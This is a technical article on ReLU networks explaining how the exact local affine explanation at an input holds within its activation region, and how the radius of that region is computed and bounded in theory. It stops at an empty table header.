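# How Far an Exact Local Explanation Holds: The Size of Activation Regions Around Real Inputs in ReLU Networks

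## ReLU gates, activation regions and the exact affine explanation

A ReLU network is a neural network built from rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The function it computes is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions, and on each region the output is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant (an affine function). Because weighted sums are easy to interpret, several research groups have proposed using the weights that apply at a given input to explain the network's output there. This explanation is exact throughout the region containing the input, whereas most explanation methods only approximate the network. It is not guaranteed to hold beyond that region, so its value depends on how large the regions around real inputs are.

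*Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024), a guide for practitioners on checking banks' predictive models, lists deep ReLU networks among the models with "exact local interpretability".

### Units and gates

A network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer first computes a pre-activation, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant called the bias. It then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If the pre-activation is positive the unit is on and passes the number through unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The on/off state of a unit at a given input is its gate, and the list of all gates in the network at that input is the activation pattern. (Authors differ on whether a unit with a pre-activation of exactly zero counts as on or off. The output is zero either way.)

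A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, two units in its first hidden layer and one in its second:

- z1 = x1 + x2 − 1
- z2 = x1 − x2 + 0.5
- z3 = 2 ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 0.3
- f = 3 ReLU(z3) − 1

At the input (1, 0.8) the pre-activations are z1 = 0.8, z2 = 0.7 and z3 = 1.2. All three gates are on, and the output is f = 2.6.

### From fixed gates to one affine function

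With all gates on, each ReLU leaves its argument alone, and the layers collapse by substitution. The second layer becomes z3 = 2z1 − z2 + 0.3 = x1 + 3x2 − 2.2, and the output becomes

f = 3x1 + 9x2 − 7.6.

At (1, 0.8) this gives 3 + 7.2 − 7.6 = 2.6, as before. Every step is exact, and the same arithmetic applies to any other input that turns on the same three gates.

The general case uses matrices. Applying ReLU to a layer amounts to multiplying each pre-activation by 1 if its gate is on and by 0 if it is off, that is, multiplying the whole vector of pre-activations by a diagonal matrix D of zeros and ones. For two hidden layers with weight matrices W1 and W2, biases b1 and b2, and an output layer W3, b3,

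f(x) = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3.

Multiplying out gives f(x) = Wx + b, with

W = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1,

b = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3.

Each further layer adds one weight matrix and one gate matrix to the product. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for any depth. If the network has no biases, the constant b is zero and only the product remains. *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens* (2025) calls this product the effective weight matrix.

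Each entry of W is a sum over paths from one input feature to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every gate on it is on, and zero otherwise. In the example, the path from x2 through z1 contributes 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 and the path through z2 contributes (−1) × (−1) × 3 = 3, so the coefficient of x2 is 9. The two paths from x1 contribute 6 and −3, so its coefficient is 3. If z2 were off, the paths through it would contribute zero and both coefficients would be 6.

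For a network with a single output, W is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Standard software computes this gradient in one backward pass, and b is then f(x) − Wx.

Convolutional networks fit the same scheme, since a convolution is a weighted sum. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) covers implementations of the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. Networks with smooth activation functions do not fit the scheme. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the nonlinear terms of several language models at their values for one input, and obtained matrices that reproduce the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. These matrices reproduce the output only at that input, whereas the formula of a ReLU network holds on a whole region.

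### Reading the coefficients

As an explanation, 3x1 + 9x2 − 7.6 gives the output's sensitivity to each feature. Raising x2 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.9, and raising x1 by the same amount raises it by 0.3. Per unit, x2 matters three times as much as x1 here. This is hard to see in the original weights, where x2 has a negative weight in z2 and z2 has a negative weight in z3.

One could also split the output into contributions of 3 from x1 and 7.2 from x2, plus a constant of −7.6. These contributions need more careful interpretation because they measure each feature from a baseline of zero, which lies outside the region. At the input (0, 0), the gates of z1 and z3 are off and the network outputs −1, not −7.6. The sensitivities describe the network near (1, 0.8) and don't depend on that baseline.

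In a classifier, W has one row per class, and the softmax function turns the resulting class scores into probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the row for a single class is partly arbitrary. Cong and colleagues instead use the differences between that class's row and each of the others, averaged over all the other classes. Adding the same vector to every row does not change these differences.

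Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, call feature importances computed from these region-wise functions "ground truth". They also concede that "importance" has more than one meaning, and that a comparison with other methods may favour whichever meaning its author prefers. The affine function correctly describes the network within its region, but the algebra does not determine which summary of that function counts as an explanation.

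### Why a region is a convex polyhedron

Each gate amounts to one inequality. In the example, all three gates are on exactly when

- x1 + x2 > 1,
- x1 − x2 > −0.5,
- x1 + 3x2 > 2.2.

Each inequality confines the input to one side of a straight line. The inputs that satisfy all three form a region with corners at (0.25, 0.75) and (0.4, 0.6) that extends without limit towards larger x1. This is the activation region of the input (1, 0.8), the set of all inputs that share its activation pattern.

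In a larger network, the argument proceeds layer by layer. The pre-activations of the first layer are affine functions of the input, so every gate in that layer gives a linear inequality. Wherever those inequalities hold, the outputs of the first layer are affine too. The pre-activations of the second layer are then affine functions of the input, and their gates give further linear inequalities. Repeating this through the last hidden layer gives one inequality per hidden unit. Each inequality defines a half-space, and the activation region is the intersection of these finitely many half-spaces, so it is a convex polyhedron. Because the region is convex, if two inputs share an activation pattern, so does every input on the line segment between them.

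Three gates allow eight patterns, but only six occur in the example network. When z2 is off, z3 must be on, because it equals 2z1 + 0.3 if z1 is on and 0.3 if z1 is off, and both values are positive.

| z1 | z2 | z3 | Output on the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 3x1 + 9x2 − 7.6 |
| on | on | off | −1 |
| on | off | on | 6x1 + 6x2 − 6.1 |
| off | on | on | −3x1 + 3x2 − 1.6 |
| off | on | off | −1 |
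| off | off | on | −0.1 |

The boundaries of deeper units bend. Where z1 is on, z3 changes sign along the line x1 + 3x2 = 2.2, and where z1 is off, along the line x2 = x1 + 0.2. The two pieces meet at (0.4, 0.6), on the line where z1 switches. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) calls such surfaces bent hyperplanes and shows that, apart from exceptional choices of weights, they bend only where they meet the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

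### Activation regions and linear regions

Two rows of the table have the same output, −1, and their regions share a border along part of the line x1 + x2 = 1. Crossing that border switches z1, but z3 is off on both sides, so nothing from the first layer reaches the output and the function does not change. A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function. The example network has six activation regions and five linear regions.

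This is the degenerate case in which a whole layer is off, here a layer with a single unit. The product of matrices then contains a zero matrix, so W is zero and the output is constant across the region. The exact explanation is that no feature has any local effect there. Hanin and Rolnick name two causes of merging, a switched-off layer and a coincidence of weights that gives two neighbouring regions the same function. They also prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions. Tseran and Montúfar (2021) point out in *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* that the merged regions need not be convex. They add that merging is more common with ReLU than with maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums and are less likely to output zero.

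Much of the literature treats activation regions and linear regions as the same thing. Rolnick and Körding (2019) explicitly assume this in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* and mention the switched-off layer as an exception. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes the assumption as true for all parameters outside a set of measure zero. That is too strong for the example network, where z3 stays off on both sides of the border after small changes to the weights, so the two activation regions still form one linear region. In networks with wide layers, inputs that switch off an entire layer are presumably rare, and Hanin and Rolnick prove that most activation regions generically lie in different linear regions.

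Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use, and give a small network that has seven activation regions but between three and five regions under the other definitions. For a user of an explanation, the difference matters only after a gate switches, because the formula always holds before then and usually, but not always, fails afterwards.

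### The closed-form method of Chu and colleagues

Early research mostly counted these regions to measure how complicated a function a network can express. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) used them to build an explanation method called OpenBox, which works for any piecewise linear activation function.

OpenBox runs an input through the network and records which linear piece each unit uses. It then multiplies the layers together, as above, to obtain W and b. For a classifier, this gives the ordinary linear classifier softmax(Wx + b), and the row of W for each class lists what Chu and colleagues call its decision features. The same multiplication, stopped at each hidden unit, yields the inequalities that bound the polyhedron on which this classifier applies. OpenBox discards the redundant inequalities and reports the coefficients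 of the rest to explain why the input belongs to this region and not to a neighbouring one.

Repeating this for every training example gives a list of such pairs, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of examples and the number of input features. OpenBox does not try to list the regions that contain no data, which would be infeasible in general. Stargalla and colleagues prove that just counting the regions is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer, so nobody expects a fast algorithm.

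Chu and colleagues define exactness as mathematical equivalence, meaning that the collection of linear classifiers, each on its own polyhedron, is the same function as the network. They also claim that similar inputs receive similar explanations, which depends on how often such inputs share a region. They compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of an input, using 600 images from each of two tasks, telling ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers. OpenBox matched the network's predictions on every image. The predictions of LIME's local models differed from the network's, dramatically so on coats and pullovers, and the probabilities they gave were sometimes outside the range from 0 to 1.

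The match confirms that the implementation is correct, but algebra already guaranteed it, because the comparison used the same inputs for which OpenBox had computed the formulas. In another experiment, which went beyond this guarantee, they set the most heavily weighted pixels to zero. The network's predictions changed more when OpenBox chose the pixels than when LIME did. Zeroing pixels may well move an image out of its polyhedron, so this result is evidence that the coefficients remained somewhat useful under larger changes, at least in networks with ten hidden units.

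How far an input can move before leaving its region seems to differ greatly between networks. Chu and colleagues trained one of those ten-unit networks with constraints that keep the weights sparse and non-negative, and a single polyhedron held more than 98% of the 8,000 training images of coats and pullovers. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 40 units on credit data and found 7,423 different activation patterns among roughly 7,900 training cases, almost one region per case. In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) cite such patterns, nearly unique to each case, as a reason to group the exact regions into a few larger ones instead of keeping them. Cong and colleagues note that an input can lie arbitrarily close to a boundary.

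Even in the example network, a moderate change to the input can make the formula fail. Lowering x2 from 0.8 to 0.3 while x1 stays at 1 brings z3 to −0.3 and turns its gate off. The network then outputs −1, but the formula 3x1 + 9x2 − 7.6 gives −1.9. How far can a given input move before the formula stops holding?

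## How the radius of a region is computed for one input

The region radius at an input is the largest r for which no gate changes anywhere within distance r. Within that distance, the exact affine explanation holds whichever way the input moves. The radius is found by dividing the absolute value of each hidden unit's pre-activation by the norm of that unit's gradient with respect to the input, then taking the smallest result. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) derived this formula for straight-line distance, and *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) derived it for a family of distances.

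### The distance to one gate's boundary

If a unit's pre-activation is an affine function of the input, z(x) = w·x + c, then w is the unit's gradient, which lists its sensitivity to each feature. Moving the input by δ changes the pre-activation by w·δ. The gate is about to flip when the pre-activation reaches zero, so the shortest move to that point is the smallest δ with w·δ = −z(x).

The radius depends on how one measures the size of a change to the input. The 2-norm is the ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the features. The max-norm is the largest absolute change in any single feature, and the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes. All three are p-norms, with p equal to 2, infinity and 1, respectively.

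If the max-norm of a move is limited to r, each feature can change by at most r. The most effective move shifts every feature by the full r in the direction that brings z closer to zero, which changes z by r times the sum of the absolute weights, or the 1-norm of w. If the 1-norm is limited to r instead, the most effective move changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and z changes by r times the max-norm of w. Under the same limit on the 2-norm, the most effective move is parallel to the gradient w and changes z by r times the 2-norm of w. In each case, w is measured in the dual of the norm that limits the move. The dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

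Hölder's inequality covers all these cases at once:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p,

and for every w some move δ attains equality. Since the move has to satisfy w·δ = −z, its size must be at least |z| / ‖w‖q, and the best move has exactly this size. This is the distance from the input to the gate's boundary.

Since the activation region is an intersection of half-spaces, a ball around the input fits inside it exactly when it fits inside every half-space. The radius is therefore the smallest of the distances:

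r(x) = min over units i of |zi(x)| / ‖∇zi(x)‖q.

A large pre-activation does not by itself mean that the boundary is far away, because the distance also depends on the gradient. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. The pre-activation and the gradient both grow tenfold, so their ratio, which gives the distance, stays the same. A unit whose gradient is zero cannot switch within the region, so the minimum is taken over the other units. In the example network, z3 has zero gradient when z1 and z2 are both off.

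### Why units in deeper layers count as flat

The derivation assumed a flat boundary. A deeper unit's boundary can bend, but only where an earlier gate flips, which is where the region ends. Within the region, the unit's gradient at the original input therefore gives its coefficients exactly.

The formula therefore extends each boundary as a flat plane, even where the real boundary bends away from that plane. The minimum distance is still correct. In the example network, all three gates are on at the input (0.35, 0.75). The flat line for z3 is 0.126 away, and its nearest point is (0.31, 0.63). At that point z1 is already off and the true value of z3 is 0.12, so z3 does not switch there. The boundary of z1 is only 0.071 away, so it determines the minimum. In general, if the nearest point of a plane lies outside the region, the straight path to it must first cross another plane, and that plane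 is closer.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give the same formula for the distance to the nearest point where the network's gradient jumps. This distance can differ from the distance to the nearest gate flip in the degenerate case where a layer is switched off. At the input (0.7, 0.4), for example, z3 is off and the output is −1. The gate of z1 flips at a distance of 0.071, but the output stays at −1 up to a distance of 0.095, where z3 turns on. In such cases, as Lee and colleagues note, the radius is a lower bound on how far the affine function remains valid.

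### The radius in the example network

From (1, 0.8), the distances to the boundaries of the three gates are as follows.

| Unit | Pre-activation | Gradient | 2-norm distance | Max-norm distance | 1-norm distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0.8 | (1, 1) | 0.566 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| z2 | 0.7 | (1, −1) | 0.495 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| z3 | 1.2 | (1, 3) | 0.379 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The radius is 0.379 in the 2-norm, 0.3 in the max-norm and 0.4 in the 1-norm. The second-layer unit z3 determines the radius in all three norms. It has the largest pre-activation, but it also has the steepest gradient, which makes its boundary the nearest. The nearest boundary point in the 2-norm is (0.88, 0.44). In the max-norm it is (0.7, 0.5), where both features have fallen by 0.3, and in the 1-norm it is (1, 0.4), where only x2 has changed.

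The max-norm radius is never larger than the 2-norm radius, which is never larger than the 1-norm radius. With D features, the max-norm radius is at least the 2-norm radius divided by the square root of D, so the two can differ by a factor of up to 28 for a 784-pixel image. A radius is therefore hard to interpret unless its norm is stated. The choice of norm seems to matter less for ranking inputs. In the networks for which Lee and colleagues computed both, the 1-norm and 2-norm radii of the test inputs had a rank correlation of at least 0.98.

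A radius also depends on the scale of the features. Lee and colleagues trained on normalised digit images from the MNIST dataset, then multiplied the radii by 0.3081, the standard deviation used in the normalisation, to express them on the original pixel scale from 0 to 1. For tabular data with income in dollars and age in years, a meaningful radius requires choosing a common scale. For images, the formula includes changes that push a pixel outside its valid range. If only valid images count, the radius can be larger than the formula gives, but never smaller.

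The same division, applied to the output, can give the distance to the network's decision boundary. Suppose a lender approves an applicant whenever f is positive. At (1, 0.8) the output is 2.6 and its gradient is (3, 9), so f reaches zero at a 2-norm distance of 2.6 / √90 = 0.274. This is the exact distance to the boundary because it is less than the region's radius of 0.379. Croce and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of classes. When the radius is smaller than the computed distance, they prove only that the decision cannot change within the radius.

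### Directional margins and the worst direction

A user who asks about a particular change to the input needs the directional margin, which is how far the input can move in a given direction before a gate flips. Along a direction v, a unit's pre-activation z changes at the rate w·v. If z moves towards zero, it reaches zero after a distance of |z| / |w·v|. The margin is the smallest of these distances across all units.

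From (1, 0.8), raising x1 increases all three pre-activations, so the margin along (1, 0) is infinite. Lowering x2 switches z3 after a change of 0.4. Lowering x1 or raising x2 switches z2 first, after a change of 0.7. If only x1 can change, the explanation holds for any change smaller than 0.7, which is almost twice the 2-norm radius, because the radius is the margin in the worst direction.

The worst direction differs little from the others in two dimensions, but it is exceptional when the input has many features. A step of length one in a random direction moves the input towards a hyperplane by the component of that direction along the hyperplane's normal. With D features, the squares of the direction's components add up to one, so each square averages 1/D and a typical component has size 1/√D. Half of all directions lead away from the hyperplane. If the hyperplane is at distance d, a typical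 direction among the rest reaches it after a distance of about √D times d. The factor √D is 28 for an MNIST image and 518 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compare the distance to an affine classifier's decision boundary along a random line, moving either way, with the shortest distance to that boundary. They prove that the ratio is √D up to constants that do not depend on D. These constants are loose for a single random direction, because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary. With two classes, the ratio is between 0.3 and 33 times √D with a probability above 70%. They also prove that for the worst direction within a random m-dimensional subspace, the ratio falls to about √(D/m), which is 10 when m is 1% of D.

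A random direction leaves the region as soon as it meets any of the network's many hyperplanes, so the full factor of √D is not guaranteed for the region as a whole. For a network with 784 inputs and 1,200 hidden units, the size Lee and colleagues used on MNIST, adding up the probabilities over all units shows that at least 95% of random directions stay inside the region out to seven times its radius. The calculation holds even though deeper boundaries bend, because it concerns only the first gate to flip.

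These factors apply to the total length of a move, but noise is usually specified by its size per feature. Independent noise with standard deviation s in each feature has a total length of about s√D, which cancels the advantage. It moves the input towards or away from any given hyperplane by a distance of order s. Pixel noise with a standard deviation close to the 2-norm radius will therefore often flip the nearest gate, however many pixels the image has.

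For other norms, the factor depends on the gradient w. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) show in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* that in the max-norm it is of the order of ‖w‖1 / ‖w‖2. This ratio is about 0.8√D when w points in a random direction and 1 when w has a single non-zero entry. A unit in the first layer of a convolutional network may take input from only a window of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so its gradient has at most 27 non-zero entries and the ratio cannot exceed 5.2, however large the image is. Random changes to every pixel therefore don't have to be much larger than the worst-case change to switch such a unit on or off.

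### Algorithms and their cost

Some of these quantities require no gradients. To find a directional margin, Lee and colleagues move the input some distance in that direction and compare its activation pattern with the original. If the patterns match, every point in between has the same pattern, because the region is convex. The algorithm increases the distance exponentially until the pattern changes, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the change. They stop when the interval is shorter than one ten-millionth, which takes 24 halvings from an interval of length one. If the pattern never changes, the margin is infinite.

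The 1-norm radius follows from the same search. A ball in the 1-norm has 2D corners, each with one feature moved up or down by r and the rest fixed. Every other point of the ball is a weighted average of corners, so if all corners lie in the region, the whole ball does. The 1-norm radius is therefore the smallest of the 2D single-feature margins. For (1, 0.8) these are infinity, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, and the minimum, 0.4, agrees with the table. The margins also give the range in which each feature can vary alone without invalidating the explanation. Lee and colleagues plotted such ranges for a network that identifies speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels.

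A max-norm ball is a cube with 2^D corners, about 10^236 for an MNIST image, which is too many to check. The formula of Croce and colleagues is far better for this norm because it needs only the 1-norm of each gradient.

The formula needs the gradient of every hidden unit, but an ordinary backward pass computes the gradient of only one unit at a time. Lee and colleagues use forward passes instead. They lock every gate in its state at the input, which makes the network a single affine function. They then feed it the zero vector and, for each of the D features, a vector with a one in that feature's position and zeros elsewhere. A unit's sensitivity to a feature is its value on that feature's vector minus its value on the zero vector.

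Three passes through the example network produce all the gradients in the table. All gates are locked on, so units pass on negative values too. The input (0, 0) gives z1 = −1, z2 = 0.5 and z3 = −2.2. The input (1, 0) gives 0, 1.5 and −1.2, so each unit's sensitivity to x1 is 1. The input (0, 1) gives 0, −0.5 and 0.8, so the sensitivities to x2 are 1, −1 and 3.

In general this takes D + 1 forward passes, which can run in parallel. On MNIST, a training step that used the gradients of all units took 0.027 seconds with this method and 0.31 seconds with backward passes. For fully connected networks, another efficient method is to multiply the matrix of gradients for one layer by the next layer's gates and weights. Lee and colleagues advise against this second method for convolutions, because writing convolutions out as explicit matrices takes a lot of computing resources.

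Even D + 1 passes take a long time for large images. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 input values. Lee and colleagues, who used one graphics processor with 12 gigabytes of memory, considered computing the exact radius impractical at this size without a cluster. Hardware has improved since 2019, but even at a thousand passes per second, one image would take about four and a half minutes and a test set of 10,000 images about a month.

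Sampling only partly solves the problem. A few hundred randomly chosen features give an unbiased estimate of the average squared gradient norm, and Lee and colleagues used such estimates to train a large network. But the radius is a minimum over units, and errors in the individual estimates can make the wrong unit look closest. Certifying that a radius is large requires a lower bound, which has to account for every unit. Showing that it is small takes much less computation, because the margin in any one direction is an upper bound on the radius, and so is the distance to any one unit's boundary, which can be computed with a single backward pass.

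### Which networks have such regions

The formula applies to any network built from affine operations and piecewise-linear activation functions. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists fully connected and convolutional layers, average pooling, residual connections and batch normalisation among the affine operations. Batch normalisation is affine only after training, when its means and variances are fixed. The formula also covers leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. Its gates still flip at zero, and the gate matrix has the small slope in place of each zero on its diagonal.

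Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, also keeps the network piecewise affine but adds boundaries. The affine function can change whenever a different value becomes the largest, so a pooling window with N values adds N − 1 inequalities. The same formula gives the distance to each of these boundaries when applied to the difference between the largest value and one of the others. To avoid the extra constraints, Lee and colleagues replaced the max-pooling layer in their residual network with average pooling.

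A standard transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no such regions when taken as a whole. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the current input, GELU and SwiGLU activations are smooth curves, and attention uses the exponentials of softmax. None of these operations is affine on any neighbourhood, so the radius is in effect zero. Golden therefore had to freeze each of these operations to obtain a matrix for a language model. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) suggests that "soft" polytopes might describe networks with GELU or similar activations, but these polytopes have no sharp boundary to measure a distance to.

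Replacing softmax with ReLU does not make attention piecewise affine. As Lai, Lim and Liu (2024) point out in *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline*, attention multiplies the queries, keys and values, which are each affine in the input, so with ReLU the result is a cubic polynomial on each piece.

A transformer's MLP blocks, the small feed-forward networks between its attention layers, still have exact regions if they use ReLU. Each block divides its own input space into polyhedra. A block usually has a single hidden layer, so the gradients are the rows of its first weight matrix and are the same for every input. Finding the radius then takes little more computation than running the block.

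McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, counted the activation patterns in a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of nested brackets, with 256 ReLU units in each block. Across 220,738 samples, the first block had 67,313 patterns and the second had 145,834, or about 3.3 and 1.5 samples per region. For large language models, *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) argues that each token of a text almost surely falls into a different region. Samples shared regions more often in McCann's first block, perhaps because the task has only nine meaningful tokens.

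Black and colleagues extend the idea to any run of consecutive piecewise linear layers, with regions defined in the input space of the first layer in the run. For example, they examined regions in the 40,768-dimensional input space of a late layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. The same radius formula applies, but the radius is then a distance between internal activations of the network. For a language model, that distance cannot be converted into a number of words that could change.

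## What theory says about the typical distance to a boundary

In a network with random weights, the typical distance from an input to the nearest boundary is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of hidden units. If the network has only one input feature, its boundaries are points on a line. When N points divide a stretch of length 1 evenly, the average distance from a random position to the nearest point is 1/(4N). When the points fall independently at random, some gaps are longer and the average is about 1/(2N). With 200 units, these distances are 0.00125 and 0.0025.

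This reasoning applies to deep networks only if each unit contributes about one boundary point to such a stretch. It is not obvious that each unit does, because the boundaries of deeper units bend and can cross the same line many times.

### Boundary area in a random network

With several input features, the boundaries are surfaces, so in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* Hanin and Rolnick replaced the number of points per unit length with the area of boundary per unit volume. They computed the expected value of this area for random weights and biases.

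Write a unit's pre-activation as z(x) = u(x) + b, where b is the bias and u(x) is the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The gate flips where b equals −u(x). If the input moves a short distance h in the direction in which u changes fastest, −u(x) sweeps over an interval of length h‖∇u‖. The path crosses the unit's boundary if the bias lies in that interval, which has a probability of about h‖∇u‖ times the density of the bias at −u(x). The expected amount of boundary is thus the gradient norm times the bias density, averaged over the random weights. Hanin and Rolnick prove that this product, integrated over a volume and summed over all units, is exactly the expected boundary area. (They count a unit only where some path of active units connects it to the output, since otherwise its gate has no effect.)

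Suppose that the mean gradient norm is at most g for every unit and that the density of each bias never exceeds p. The expected area per unit volume, λ, then satisfies

λ ≤ g p N.

Depth affects the bound only through g. He initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. The mean squared gradient norm is then 2 for every unit in every layer, so g is at most √2. The bound is therefore the same for ten layers of 20 units as for one layer of 200.

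The condition on the biases also matters, because if all biases are zero, p is infinite and every first-layer boundary passes through the origin.

### From area to distance

Choose an input uniformly at random from some volume. Its radius r is at most ε if it lies within ε of the boundary, in other words inside a thin tube around it. A flat piece of boundary with area S has a tube that extends ε to each side, with volume 2εS. The whole tube therefore takes up at most a fraction of about 2ελ of the volume, so

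P(r > ε) ≥ 1 − 2ελ.

The mean radius is the integral of P(r > ε) over all positive ε. The right-hand side falls from 1 to 0 as ε grows from 0 to 1/(2λ), and the triangle under it has area 1/(4λ). This gives

E[r] ≥ 1/(4λ) ≥ 1/(4 g p N).

Evenly spaced points on a line attain 1/(4λ), so that part of the bound cannot be improved in general.

This argument is only approximate because, where the boundary bends, the tube includes a wedge on the outer side of the bend that the flat pieces don't cover. The terms Hanin and Rolnick add for these edges and corners change only the constant.

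The radius formula from the previous section avoids this problem. The radius is at most ε only if some unit has |u(x) + b| ≤ ε‖∇u(x)‖, so that its bias lies in an interval of length 2ε‖∇u(x)‖ centered at −u(x). The bias is independent of u(x), so this has probability at most 2εgp on average over the weights. Summing over all N units gives P(r ≤ ε) ≤ 2εgpN and the same bound on the mean, with no correction for corners. This version also holds at any fixed input, including a real photograph, as long as the weights are random and independent of it.

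Some activation functions have more than one breakpoint, and each one adds a boundary. Hard tanh, which is linear between −1 and 1 and flat outside, has two. With T breakpoints there are T intervals in which the bias could fall, so the bound becomes

E[r] ≥ 1/(4 T g p N).

The first version of Hanin and Rolnick's paper has T in the numerator, as does an appendix of the later version. That cannot be right, because adding boundaries would then move them further from the input. The error makes no difference for ReLU, where T is 1.

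For He initialisation and normally distributed biases with standard deviation σ, the bound is 0.44σ/N. Hanin and Rolnick used σ = 0.001 in their experiments, which gives a bound of 0.00044/N, but they measured average distances of around 1/N. The bound is so loose because it uses the highest bias density everywhere, although for most units u(x) is far outside the narrow range of the biases.

A direct calculation for the first layer is much closer. With small biases, the signed distance from an input to a first-layer boundary is the component of the input along a random direction. This distance is approximately normal with standard deviation s, the root mean square of the input's features, so its density at zero is 0.4/s. If deeper layers have the same density, λ is about 0.4N/s and the mean radius is at least about 0.63s/N. If the boundaries were scattered independently, the mean radius would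 be 1.25s/N.

The theorem and this estimate both give lower bounds on the mean radius. At initialisation, the first layer also gives an upper bound. Its units are independent, so the nearest of its n boundaries is about 1.25s/n away on average, and further layers can only reduce the radius. For three layers of 64 units and s = 1, the mean radius therefore lies between roughly 0.003 and 0.02.

### Why exponential region counts do not apply

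A network with N units has at most 2^N activation patterns, and in some deep networks the number of regions grows exponentially with N. Hanin and Rolnick discuss a construction by Telgarsky (2015) that produces a sawtooth with 2^n teeth from only 3n + 4 units. With 34 units it has 1,024 teeth. If all the teeth lie in an interval of length 1, the average linear piece, which is half a tooth, is about 0.0005 long, whereas the 1/N rule gives 1/34, or about 0.03.

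The network builds the sawtooth by applying a tent function repeatedly, once per layer. The tent rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the second. Each additional layer doubles both the number of teeth and their slope, so the gradients grow exponentially with depth and no moderate value of g bounds them.

In random networks with a sensible initialisation, gradients stay at a constant size, so each unit's slope is bounded. Such a unit can cross its threshold many times in a short interval only if its value oscillates within a narrow range around the threshold. When biases are spread out, the threshold rarely falls in that range. Hanin and Rolnick therefore expect each unit to add a constant number of pieces along a line rather than multiply the number already there.

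The sawtooth is also fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared. A tooth doubles again only if it passes the next layer's threshold, so that layer adds no teeth where noise has left a peak too low.

A network can still have very many regions when they are no narrower than 1/N. Hanin and Rolnick use a rough scaling argument to expect about N^d regions in d dimensions, or about N in each direction. In a square slice of the input space of a 192-unit network, they counted about 40,000 regions, close to 192 squared.

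### The exact density at initialisation

For normally distributed weights and biases, Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, replace the bounds with an explicit density. In a network with one input t, the expected number of gate flips per unit length, for each unit in a given layer, is

ρ(t) = √(AB) / (π(A + Bt²)).

Here A is the variance of the unit's pre-activation at t = 0, and B is the variance of its slope. At position t the pre-activation has variance A + Bt².

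In the first layer, A is the variance of the biases and B that of the weights. Each further layer multiplies both by half of its weight variance γ, because ReLU passes on half of the mean square of a symmetric input, and then adds its own bias variance β to A:

A_new = β + γA/2, B_new = γB/2.

(The actual weights of these layers have variance γ divided by the width of the previous layer.)

The density follows from the Kac–Rice formula. The rate at which a random function crosses zero at t is its probability density at zero, multiplied by its mean absolute slope given that its value is zero. For a pre-activation with variance V = A + Bt², the first factor is 1/√(2πV). The slope, given a value of zero, has variance AB/V, so its mean absolute value is √(2AB/(πV)). Multiplying the two factors gives ρ(t).

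This is exact in the first layer at any width. For deeper layers, Özkan and Hirsch first fix the weights of the preceding layers, which makes the pre-activation affine on each existing piece, and obtain an exact formula that depends on those weights. They then prove that the average approaches ρ(t) as the layers become wide.

The result was checked on the interval from −1 to 1 with β = γ = 1 in every layer. Integrating ρ(t) gives 1/2 for the first layer, so 64 units should produce an average of 32 flips and 33 affine pieces. Simulated random networks had an average of 33.08 pieces. The integrals for the second and third layers are 1/3 and about 0.23.

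| Units per hidden layer | Pieces by the formula | Pieces in simulations |
|---|---|---|
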